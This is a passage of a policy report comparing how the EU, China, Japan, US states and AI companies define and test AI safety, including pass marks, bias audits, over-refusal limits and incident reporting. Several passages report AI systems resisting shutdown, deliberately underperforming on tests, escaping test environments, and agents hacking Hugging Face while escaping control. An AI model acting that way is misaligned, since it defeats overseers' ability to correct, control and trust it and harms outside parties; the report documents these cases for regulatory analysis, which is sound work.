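For each of the four named risks, a developer must work out how the harm might happen, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. The code requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, but it doesn't prescribe a particular test. Its examples include question sets, red-teaming, simulations, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous.

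It is more specific about how to run the tests:

- Testers need suitable expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work on the risk in question.
- They should usually get at least 20 business days.
- They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, if one exists.
- They must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out the model's abilities, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms.

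The developer judges whether a model's risk is acceptable using "systemic risk tiers", which it defines before deciding whether to go ahead. Tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a level that the model hasn't reached. In the third draft's partial example for cyber offence, the unacceptable tier was a model that could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at or below the cost of human experts. The developer must add a safety margin and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

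If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer can't proceed until it is. That may mean delaying the model, restricting it or withdrawing it from sale. Independent evaluators with no financial ties to the developer must also test the model. The developer can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if an early search, such as a 20-day public call, finds nobody qualified.

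Finally, the developer must send the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. The report contains the test results, the reasons for going ahead, and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Choosing the examples at random makes it harder for a developer to show only its best results.

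CSET called this chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Unlike the White House pledges and the June 2026 American order, it covers all five steps from a definition to a test. Its weak point is that developers still set their own pass mark, as they do under the Seoul commitments, although they now have to justify it to a regulator.

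### What happens to every other risk

The final code requires developers to look beyond the four named risks. Developers first list risks the model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code's examples include discrimination, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, and risks to privacy, freedom of expression, the environment and economic security. Developers then examine the nature and causes of each risk and decide which are systemic.

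This is stronger than the third draft, which described such risks as being for "potential consideration". The drafters also expanded the possible causes of systemic risk to include abilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The critics had therefore won some concessions, but a systemic risk still had to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

| | One of the four named risks | Another risk that the developer judges systemic | A risk that the developer judges not systemic |
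|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the harm | In the code | Written by the developer | None required |
| Evaluations | Required | Required | None |
| Pass mark | Measurable tiers | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk | None |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Required, with the same exceptions | None |
| Report to the AI Office | Results and reasons for going ahead | Results and reasons for going ahead | Account of how the developer searched for risks |

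A developer that classes discrimination as a systemic risk must test for it almost as thoroughly as for biological weapons. The important difference is that the developer decides whether discrimination counts as one. For example, a company might identify "discrimination in hiring" as a possible risk, note that much weaker models also treat applicants unequally, and conclude that the risk isn't specific to its new model. If it explains this reasoning in its report and runs no bias tests, then on the drafters' reading of the Act it has still followed the code.

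A company has a strong incentive to reach that conclusion, since the alternative is weeks of testing that might give it a reason to delay its product. Outside evaluators might not correct it. CDT pointed out that the third draft didn't require them to look for risks the developer had missed, and the final text ties their work to the risks the developer has identified. The AI Office can question the decision because it receives the full report, but the public might see only a summary or nothing.

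The code deals with rights more directly in its rules for reporting incidents. A developer that learns its model has led to a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights must report it within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. So a company might have no duty to test for discrimination before release but still have to report it afterwards if someone notices it. Bias in automated decisions is hard to notice because a rejected applicant rarely sees how the program scored anyone else.

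### Enforcement reaches the four risks first

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain's institute has no comparable powers. The Commission's powers would be especially useful against a developer that set its risk tiers too high for any plausible model to reach.

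The high-risk track, which was supposed to deal with discrimination, has meanwhile been delayed. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the duties for systems such as hiring tools were due to start. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into products that already need safety approval to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

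The delay weakens the drafters' case for removing discrimination from the code. In March 2025 they could reasonably expect the Act's rules on high-risk systems to apply about 17 months later. Now, for 16 months, the Commission can penalise a developer that fails to evaluate its model for cyber offence, while the maker of a hiring tool has no duty under the Act to check its data for bias. European discrimination law still applies, so an employer that uses a biased tool can lose in court. But a rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination before suing, whereas the postponed rules would require the seller to look for it first.

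The same amendment led to much faster action on a different harm to fundamental rights. It banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Neither harm was ever a compulsory risk in the code, but lawmakers could agree that nobody should sell such an app, so they did not have to settle the harder question of how much of the risk is acceptable.

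## China and Japan: broad definitions and their test guides

China and Japan both count discrimination and privacy as matters of AI safety, while the EU code gives them only a minor role. A broad definition does not always lead to vague tests. Japan's guide is loose and has no pass marks, but China's standard sets how many questions a company must ask its model and how many answers may fail.

### What *anquan* covers

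*Anquan* covers both safety and security, so translators have to choose between them. China's main standards body for AI safety is a cybersecurity committee, TC260. When CSET translated TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), it chose "safety" because the text mostly deals with accidents and unforeseen problems. TC260's own English title for the document uses "security".

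Official usage also extends to politics. The first category of risk in the 2024 standard is content that violates "socialist core values", which includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the country's image. The other categories, which would be familiar to policymakers in the EU or UK, are discrimination, business misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

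The definition has kept growing since then. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists hallucination, biased algorithms and loss of human control as risks. It also includes foreign export controls, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

### Thirty-one risks

In April 2025, the Chinese government issued a revised version of the 2024 document as a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, though companies have a strong reason to follow it. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) keeps the 31 risks in five categories and the main pass marks.

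Each company builds its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it at least once a month. The bank must cover every risk, but some risks get more questions than others.

| Category | Risks listed | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum blocked keywords per risk | In the refusal test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | 50 | 200 | Yes |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 100 | Yes |
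| Business misconduct, including copyright | 5 | 20 | None | No |
| Individual rights, including privacy | 7 | 20 | None | No |
| Accuracy and reliability in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | None | No |
| Weapons and loss of control | 0 | None | None | No |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870.

The standard then sets pass marks for the model and its training data:

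- **Answers:** People judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank, and software judges at least 1,000 more. In each sample, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.
- **Refusals:** The company draws at least 300 questions from a separate bank of questions that the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of them.
- **Over-refusals:** The company draws at least 300 from a third bank of questions that the model should answer. It may refuse no more than 5%.
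- **Training data:** Reviewers check at least 4,000 items by hand and must find at least 96% of them clean. Software checks at least 10% of the data, with a pass mark of 98%.

The over-refusal limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The third bank must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

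### How a service passes or fails

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot under the 2025 standard. Reviewers find 930 of 1,000 answers clean (93%), and the software finds 940 clean (94%), so the chatbot passes that part. It also passes the refusal test, refusing 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%). But it refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer (7%), which is too many. The chatbot therefore fails the standard's section on model output, which requires every result to meet its mark.

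The company now has to make the model less cautious, so that it refuses at most 15 of those 300 questions. If the company overdoes this, the model may start answering questions it should refuse. The model can lose only three of its 288 correct refusals without falling below 95%.

Khlaaf's complaint about missing pass marks doesn't apply to this test, but the 90% mark has a serious weakness because it pools all 31 risks. If the company wrote only the minimum number of questions on individual rights, they make up 140 of the 2,000 in its bank, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 70. The chatbot could therefore give bad answers to all 70 questions on privacy, defamation and the other individual rights and still score 93%.

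A model that failed every question on politics or discrimination couldn't pass. Those categories would make up at least 20% and 22.5% of an average sample, and both also appear in the refusal test. Separate pass marks for each category would fix the problem without new questions.

The discrimination questions are limited in a different way, because they check only whether an answer contains discriminatory content, such as an insult to people from one region. Britain's career-advice test looked for unequal treatment, which a model can show without writing anything offensive, but these questions don't require testers to look for it.

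Companies also have a lot of control over how hard the test is, because they write the questions and set the procedures for judging the answers. One company's 93% may therefore reflect an easier test than another's 91%. The standard suggests improving a model with a bank of risky questions and then retesting it. It doesn't require the company to keep those questions out of the final test, a precaution that the international network of institutes recommended in 2026.

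### What happens after a failure

The test matters because of a 2023 regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 17 requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. That description is broad enough to include most public chatbots. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says the 2024 document gave this assessment a clear standard.

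Under the 2024 version, a company includes its assessment report in its filing. It can do the assessment itself or hire a third party. If it does its own, senior managers must sign the report, including its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts.

A failed item doesn't automatically block the service, at least in the text of the standard. The company marks the item "does not conform", explains why, and describes how it plans to meet the requirement. The overall result is then "partially met", and the regulator decides what to do. The 2025 version is simpler, with each section either compliant or non-compliant. It also moves the refusal limits into an appendix of reference methods but keeps the 90% mark in the main requirements.

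CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. Companies including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei also helped draft the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies' involvement probably made the tests more practical, but it is another reason to have the scores checked independently.

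### Precise about what?

The most important objection to the Chinese test is that it can measure censorship as accurately as protection from harm. A model that truthfully describes a government failure might lose a point for harming the country's image, and that would count the same in the final score as the point it would lose for insulting women.

CSET makes a similar point about a companion draft, the Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, which treats suppressing criticism of Party rule and unflattering material about China as part of safety. Filtering the training data is harder for users to notice, because the model may never learn the facts it would otherwise have to withhold.

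The limit on over-refusal offers some protection, since it prevents a company from blocking every question about Chinese history. But it also means that a model has to answer some politically sensitive questions, and its answers still have to avoid the prohibited content. TC260's 2024 version went further by instructing companies to guide their models towards "positive" content, but the 2025 standard doesn't include this instruction.

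The same political answer could raise a model's score on a Chinese government test and lower it on an American one. When the US government compared Chinese and American models in 2025, it marked DeepSeek down for repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The Chinese standard is still partly useful as a safety test, because its questions on discrimination, privacy and dangerous medical errors concern harms that people elsewhere also want to prevent. But someone who sees only a pooled score of 93% can't tell whether the model protects its users well or is mainly good at avoiding politics. Publishing the score for each category would help here as well.

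### Weapons and loss of control come later

The 2024 standard mentions the dangers that narrow definitions emphasise, but only in one sentence of its general provisions. That sentence tells companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. It sets no questions, sample size or pass mark for these dangers, and the 2025 standard omits it. A company could still put a question about making a bomb under "promotion of terrorism", but it is not required to.

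These risks moved into a separate series of guidance documents. TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and the second a year later. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second framework's treatment of extreme risks as a clear advance on the first. The second framework warned that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. It suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations to guard against loss of control. It also discussed falling demand for traditional labour.

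An inspector could test some of these measures, for example by pressing the stop button while a model is doing a task. But Framework 2.0 isn't binding. It introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The level depends on how a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for this grading. Regulators could use the grades to see which systems deserve attention, but a grade wouldn't by itself show that a system was safe.

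Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn the framework into binding standards and rules faster than the United States would with similar guidance. They had some reason to, since standards for labelling AI-generated content had followed the first framework within months. Progress on severe risks has been slower. TC260 set up a dedicated AI safety working group, which first met on 31 March 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Its chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The committee had previously handled AI safety in a group that also covered quantum computing.

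TC260 has also proposed eight standards for AI agents, including one on security testing. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the report behind them as mostly about near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. Concordia AI expects the first result to be a general framework standard, so the tests may come later.

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's cybersecurity week, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports. The framework is much more specific about loss of control. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue working, models that deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety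 evaluations themselves. It would be hard to detect with the 2025 standard's question banks, which test what a model writes and not what it does when it has access to tools.

Some Chinese organisations already test for severe risks outside the filing system. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* cites a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, that requires tests for extreme risks before release. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. None of these risks seems to have a pass mark comparable to the 90% rule.

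China required at least 50 questions on each of 17 political and discrimination risks and none on pathogens. The government set these minimums for the risks it most wanted companies to control. Sheehan and Singer write that control over political content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. Dilution is a weaker explanation for the lack of pathogen questions. Reviewers who can recognise an insult to the national image aren't virologists, so the political questions probably didn't take scarce experts away from weapons testing.

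### Japan's ten perspectives

Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024, published its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* that September. The guide defines AI safety through six elements: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security and transparency. Because safety is only one of the six, a system that is unfair or opaque falls short of the definition even if it is physically harmless.

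From these elements the institute derives ten perspectives for evaluating systems built on large language models:

1. Control of toxic output
2. Prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation
3. Fairness and inclusion
4. Handling of high-risk and unintended uses
5. Privacy protection
6. Security
7. Explainability
8. Robustness
9. Data quality
10. Verifiability

For each perspective, the guide describes a goal and gives sample items to check. Under toxic output, an evaluator would check whether the system refuses to give information useful for crime or terrorism. Under fairness, the evaluator would look for harmful bias against particular groups and consider whether users can easily understand the answers. The privacy items concern leaks of personal information, and the security items include attempts to manipulate the system through its prompts. The guide has no separate perspective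 for loss of control.

The guide doesn't specify how many questions to ask or what share of bad answers counts as a failure. Developers and providers choose the items that suit their system and decide what result is good enough. They have no legal duty to use the guide, and Japan's 2025 law promoting AI includes no fines for companies with unsafe models.

There is a good argument for leaving numerical limits out of the Japanese guide, because a hospital's chatbot and a game character need different ones, as Khlaaf and Myers West would point out. But someone still has to set each limit, and the guide leaves that to the company selling the product. It works well as a checklist for developers who want to be careful, but gives regulators and customers little help with those who don't.

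### Same breadth, different tests

The two countries' documents differ much more in their later steps than in the harms they list.

| | China's service standard | China's frameworks on severe risks | Japan's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed risk | 31 risks, from subversion to privacy | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, among others | Ten perspectives, from toxic output to verifiability |
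| Named test | Question banks with minimum samples | Standards still in preparation | Sample items for each perspective |
| Pass mark | 90% clean answers; 95% and 5% for refusals | None known | None |
| Consequence | Results go into the filing before launch | None | None |
| Outside check | Regulator receives the report; third-party assessor optional | Voluntary tests by research groups | None required |

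The Chinese standard shows that a government can set numerical limits for a long and varied list of harms. It probably did so because of the filing system, in which officials have to accept or question thousands of pages of company paperwork and need a standard to compare them with. Japan's institute did not have to judge company filings. If Japan made its guide a condition for selling AI to hospitals, for example, someone would soon have to decide how many wrong or biased answers a hospital could accept.

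## Local and state laws: bias audits and catastrophic-risk reports

Some American laws regulate only one kind of harm from AI. New York City's Local Law 144 covers bias in hiring software, while California and New York State have laws about catastrophes involving the most advanced models. If long lists of harms are the reason tests are weak, laws this narrow should require strong tests.

### A ratio for hiring tools

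Under Local Law 144, an employer in the city may not use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

The regulations for New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) require every audit to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 20 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 20% divided by 30%, or 0.67. The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but need not calculate them by age or disability.

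Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, a consistency that most official instructions for testing AI can't ensure. But the ratio ignores sample size. If a tool selects 20 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, the ratio is 0.67. Even if the tool treated women and men alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. If it selects 200 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men, the ratio is still 0.67, but chance is a very unlikely explanation.

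A larger problem arises with tools that score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median for all candidates. Suppose 48 of 100 women and 52 of 100 men score above the median, which gives women a ratio of 0.92. The employer then interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 5 women and 15 men. The ratio for interviews is 0.33, but the employer only has to publish 0.92.

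The rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written at an auditing firm that built software for these audits, lists the reliability of the data among the law's main difficulties.

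Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but an employer that publishes 0.67 has complied with the city's law and can keep using the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and a low ratio could help a rejected applicant in court, so employers with bad results have a good reason not to publish them.

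### Who has to publish?

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer whose recruiters give a tool's score the same weight as the CV can conclude that it needs no audit, and an outsider would find it very hard to prove otherwise.

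In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators take the position of job seekers and check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

Outsiders don't know how many of these employers used a covered tool, so the figures don't show that 95% broke the law. Eighteen audits would be excellent compliance if 20 employers used one, but terrible if 200 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit can't show whether an employer has broken the law. They also found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may really produce such even results, or employers with worse results may not have published them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites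 a separate count of only 19 published audits across the city in the law's first six months.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, could have resolved some of this uncertainty by asking employers how they used their tools. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports.

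Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department also did little to look for violations on its own. Relying on complaints works badly here because applicants can't complain about a tool the employer never disclosed.

The size of the fines is less of a problem, because each day of use counts as a separate violation. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe over $500,000 if it were caught.

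Enforcement may be improving. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official. That alert covers the department's work in general, so it's weak evidence about hiring audits.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

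California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting rule. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

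- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This is about as narrow as a legal definition of AI safety gets. It excludes bias, privacy, jobs and political persuasion, although Britain's institute tests for political persuasion and the EU code makes such testing compulsory. It would also exclude a model that helped someone kill 30 people, unless the model could foreseeably have contributed to something worse.

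Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces the risk, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its model weights. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

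SB 53 doesn't name any test that a developer must run. A California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill set no particular standards for developers' disclosures and asked them to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53* that legislators also left out the outside audits in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

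Unlike the voluntary pledges, SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with its hacking ability. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

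That dispute shows a weakness in making companies keep promises they write themselves. The more precisely a company describes its tests and limits, the easier it is to prove a violation, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to be vague. The company can also loosen its framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification.

Supporters of SB 53 can reasonably answer the complaint about missing tests by saying that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency suits such a technology. A hacking test written into law in 2025 might well have been useless a year later. But legislators could have done what the EU code does and set rules for how to test without choosing the questions.

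The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also defends the law but warns that the reports could become "routine filings and formal checklists". The narrow definition doesn't prevent this, because a company can fill in a form about biological weapons as mechanically as one about bias.

### The hack that nobody had to report

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was close to the kind of event the law's supporters had feared. But according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California concluded that the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold.

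The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

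The hackers reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face, and nobody was hurt. Incidents like this are valuable because they give warning without a disaster, but the law's high threshold excludes many of them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that replacing SB 1047 with a narrower law had been a mistake.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. The company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal fits the July hack very closely. An executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* pointed out that it might also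 burden smaller rivals, but that doesn't make it a bad idea.

Monitoring matters at least as much as the reporting threshold, because a company can't report an incident within 15 days, or by any other deadline, if it doesn't know the incident has happened. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed signs of the escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

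The state filed that complaint on 16 November, under California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. It also says OpenAI disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, then admitted to investigators that there were more than 80, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state wants a court order to end the practices and up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

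The court hasn't ruled on these allegations, but prosecutors could respond to the hack with laws that don't define AI safety, while the law written for rogue AI didn't require a report. Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill with "speed limits" on AI development, as CBS News reports in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

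### New York State follows California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with amendments that brought it close to SB 53, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes in *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Both laws use thresholds of more than 50 people or $1 billion and require large developers to publish a framework, but neither names a test.

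The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a bad test result could have blocked a release. The amendments removed this ban. Testers couldn't have applied "unreasonable" directly as a pass mark, but courts could have used it to decide that a company had set its own limits too high.

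New York's law is tougher than California's in other ways. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state has also created an office to oversee developers, and that office opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, as EconoTimes reports in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

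The public will see little of what the office learns from incident reports, because they are exempt from the state's public-records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). The office's ability to question companies will depend on its staff, and it hired its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

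### Colorado's wider duty

Colorado tried a broader approach to discrimination with its 2024 AI Act, which covered systems that influence important decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, and legal or government services. Developers and the organisations using their systems would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Most of those organisations would also have had to assess each system's effects every year.

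This would have closed the gap that lets New York City employers avoid an audit by giving a tool slightly less weight in their decisions. But the act didn't specify a metric or a passing score, so a company could have written a long assessment without calculating anything like an impact ratio.

Legislators delayed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May, before it took effect, with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the yearly assessments. It relies more on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and offering human review. These rights may help someone who has already lost a job or a loan, but they don't require anyone to test the system beforehand.

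### What was missing from each law

| | Local Law 144 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Colorado's 2024 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Race and sex bias in hiring and promotion | Catastrophic risk | Discrimination in many important decisions |
| Required measure | Impact ratio | None | None |
| Coverage | Depends on how heavily an employer relies on the tool | Computing power and revenue | Most systems that influence those decisions |
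| Pass mark | None | Thresholds that each company sets | "Reasonable care" |
| Required outside test or audit | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Enforcement so far | Very weak | No known SB 53 penalty; RAISE not yet in force | Replaced before it began |

Every bias audit in New York City contains an impact ratio, so researchers could compare employers and notice how few reported a low one. California has no equivalent metric, so two AI companies that publish summaries under SB 53 may have used different tests for biological weapons, in which case a reader can't tell which model is more dangerous.

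California's law is clearer than New York's about whom it covers. A company knows its revenue and roughly how much computing power it used, and regulators can check both. Regulators can therefore tell that a large developer has broken the law if it releases a frontier model without a report, but a New York employer that publishes nothing may have done nothing wrong.

Adding a pass mark to Local Law 144 without fixing its coverage could make matters worse. If employers had to stop using any tool with a ratio below 0.8, those with bad results would have more reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them. The city would probably see fewer audits and better scores, and might mistake that for progress. The city would do better to make every employer that uses such software register it first, whatever weight recruiters give the results.

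SB 53's missing measure is a more urgent problem than the size of its fines. Higher fines would make companies more careful to follow their frameworks, but wouldn't make the frameworks stricter. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Those changes would help regulators challenge a weak test, which they can't do from a company's summary alone.

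An Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026 requires AI developers to have an independent auditor examine their safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction requires, according to Dunne (2026) of George Washington University. New York City's experience suggests that audits are much more useful when the law also specifies what the auditor must measure.

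## What AI companies test and publish before release

SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves, so the law is only as strict as those documents. The frameworks, also called frontier safety policies, set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies also run routine tests for other harms, such as bad answers to users in distress, and publish many of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. They usually do not commit in advance to any specific response if a model scores poorly on these tests.

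### Conditions of release

Under its policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has tracked three risks since April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up research on AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still assesses all three. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for any of these risks needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them while OpenAI is developing and using it internally.

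OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above SB 53's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Hiring bias is measurable but neither new nor severe in this sense, so OpenAI's criteria exclude it before testing is considered.

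*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's policy with the MIT list of 24 kinds of risk and found that the policy gave no priority to evaluating 21 of them. In the policy, OpenAI planned to research the risks from nuclear and radiological weapons but not to evaluate them systematically, although it had promised the White House in 2023 that it would red-team for radiological risks.

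Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers a similar range of risks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its model had reached only the first level. The company also assesses automated AI research and the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe.

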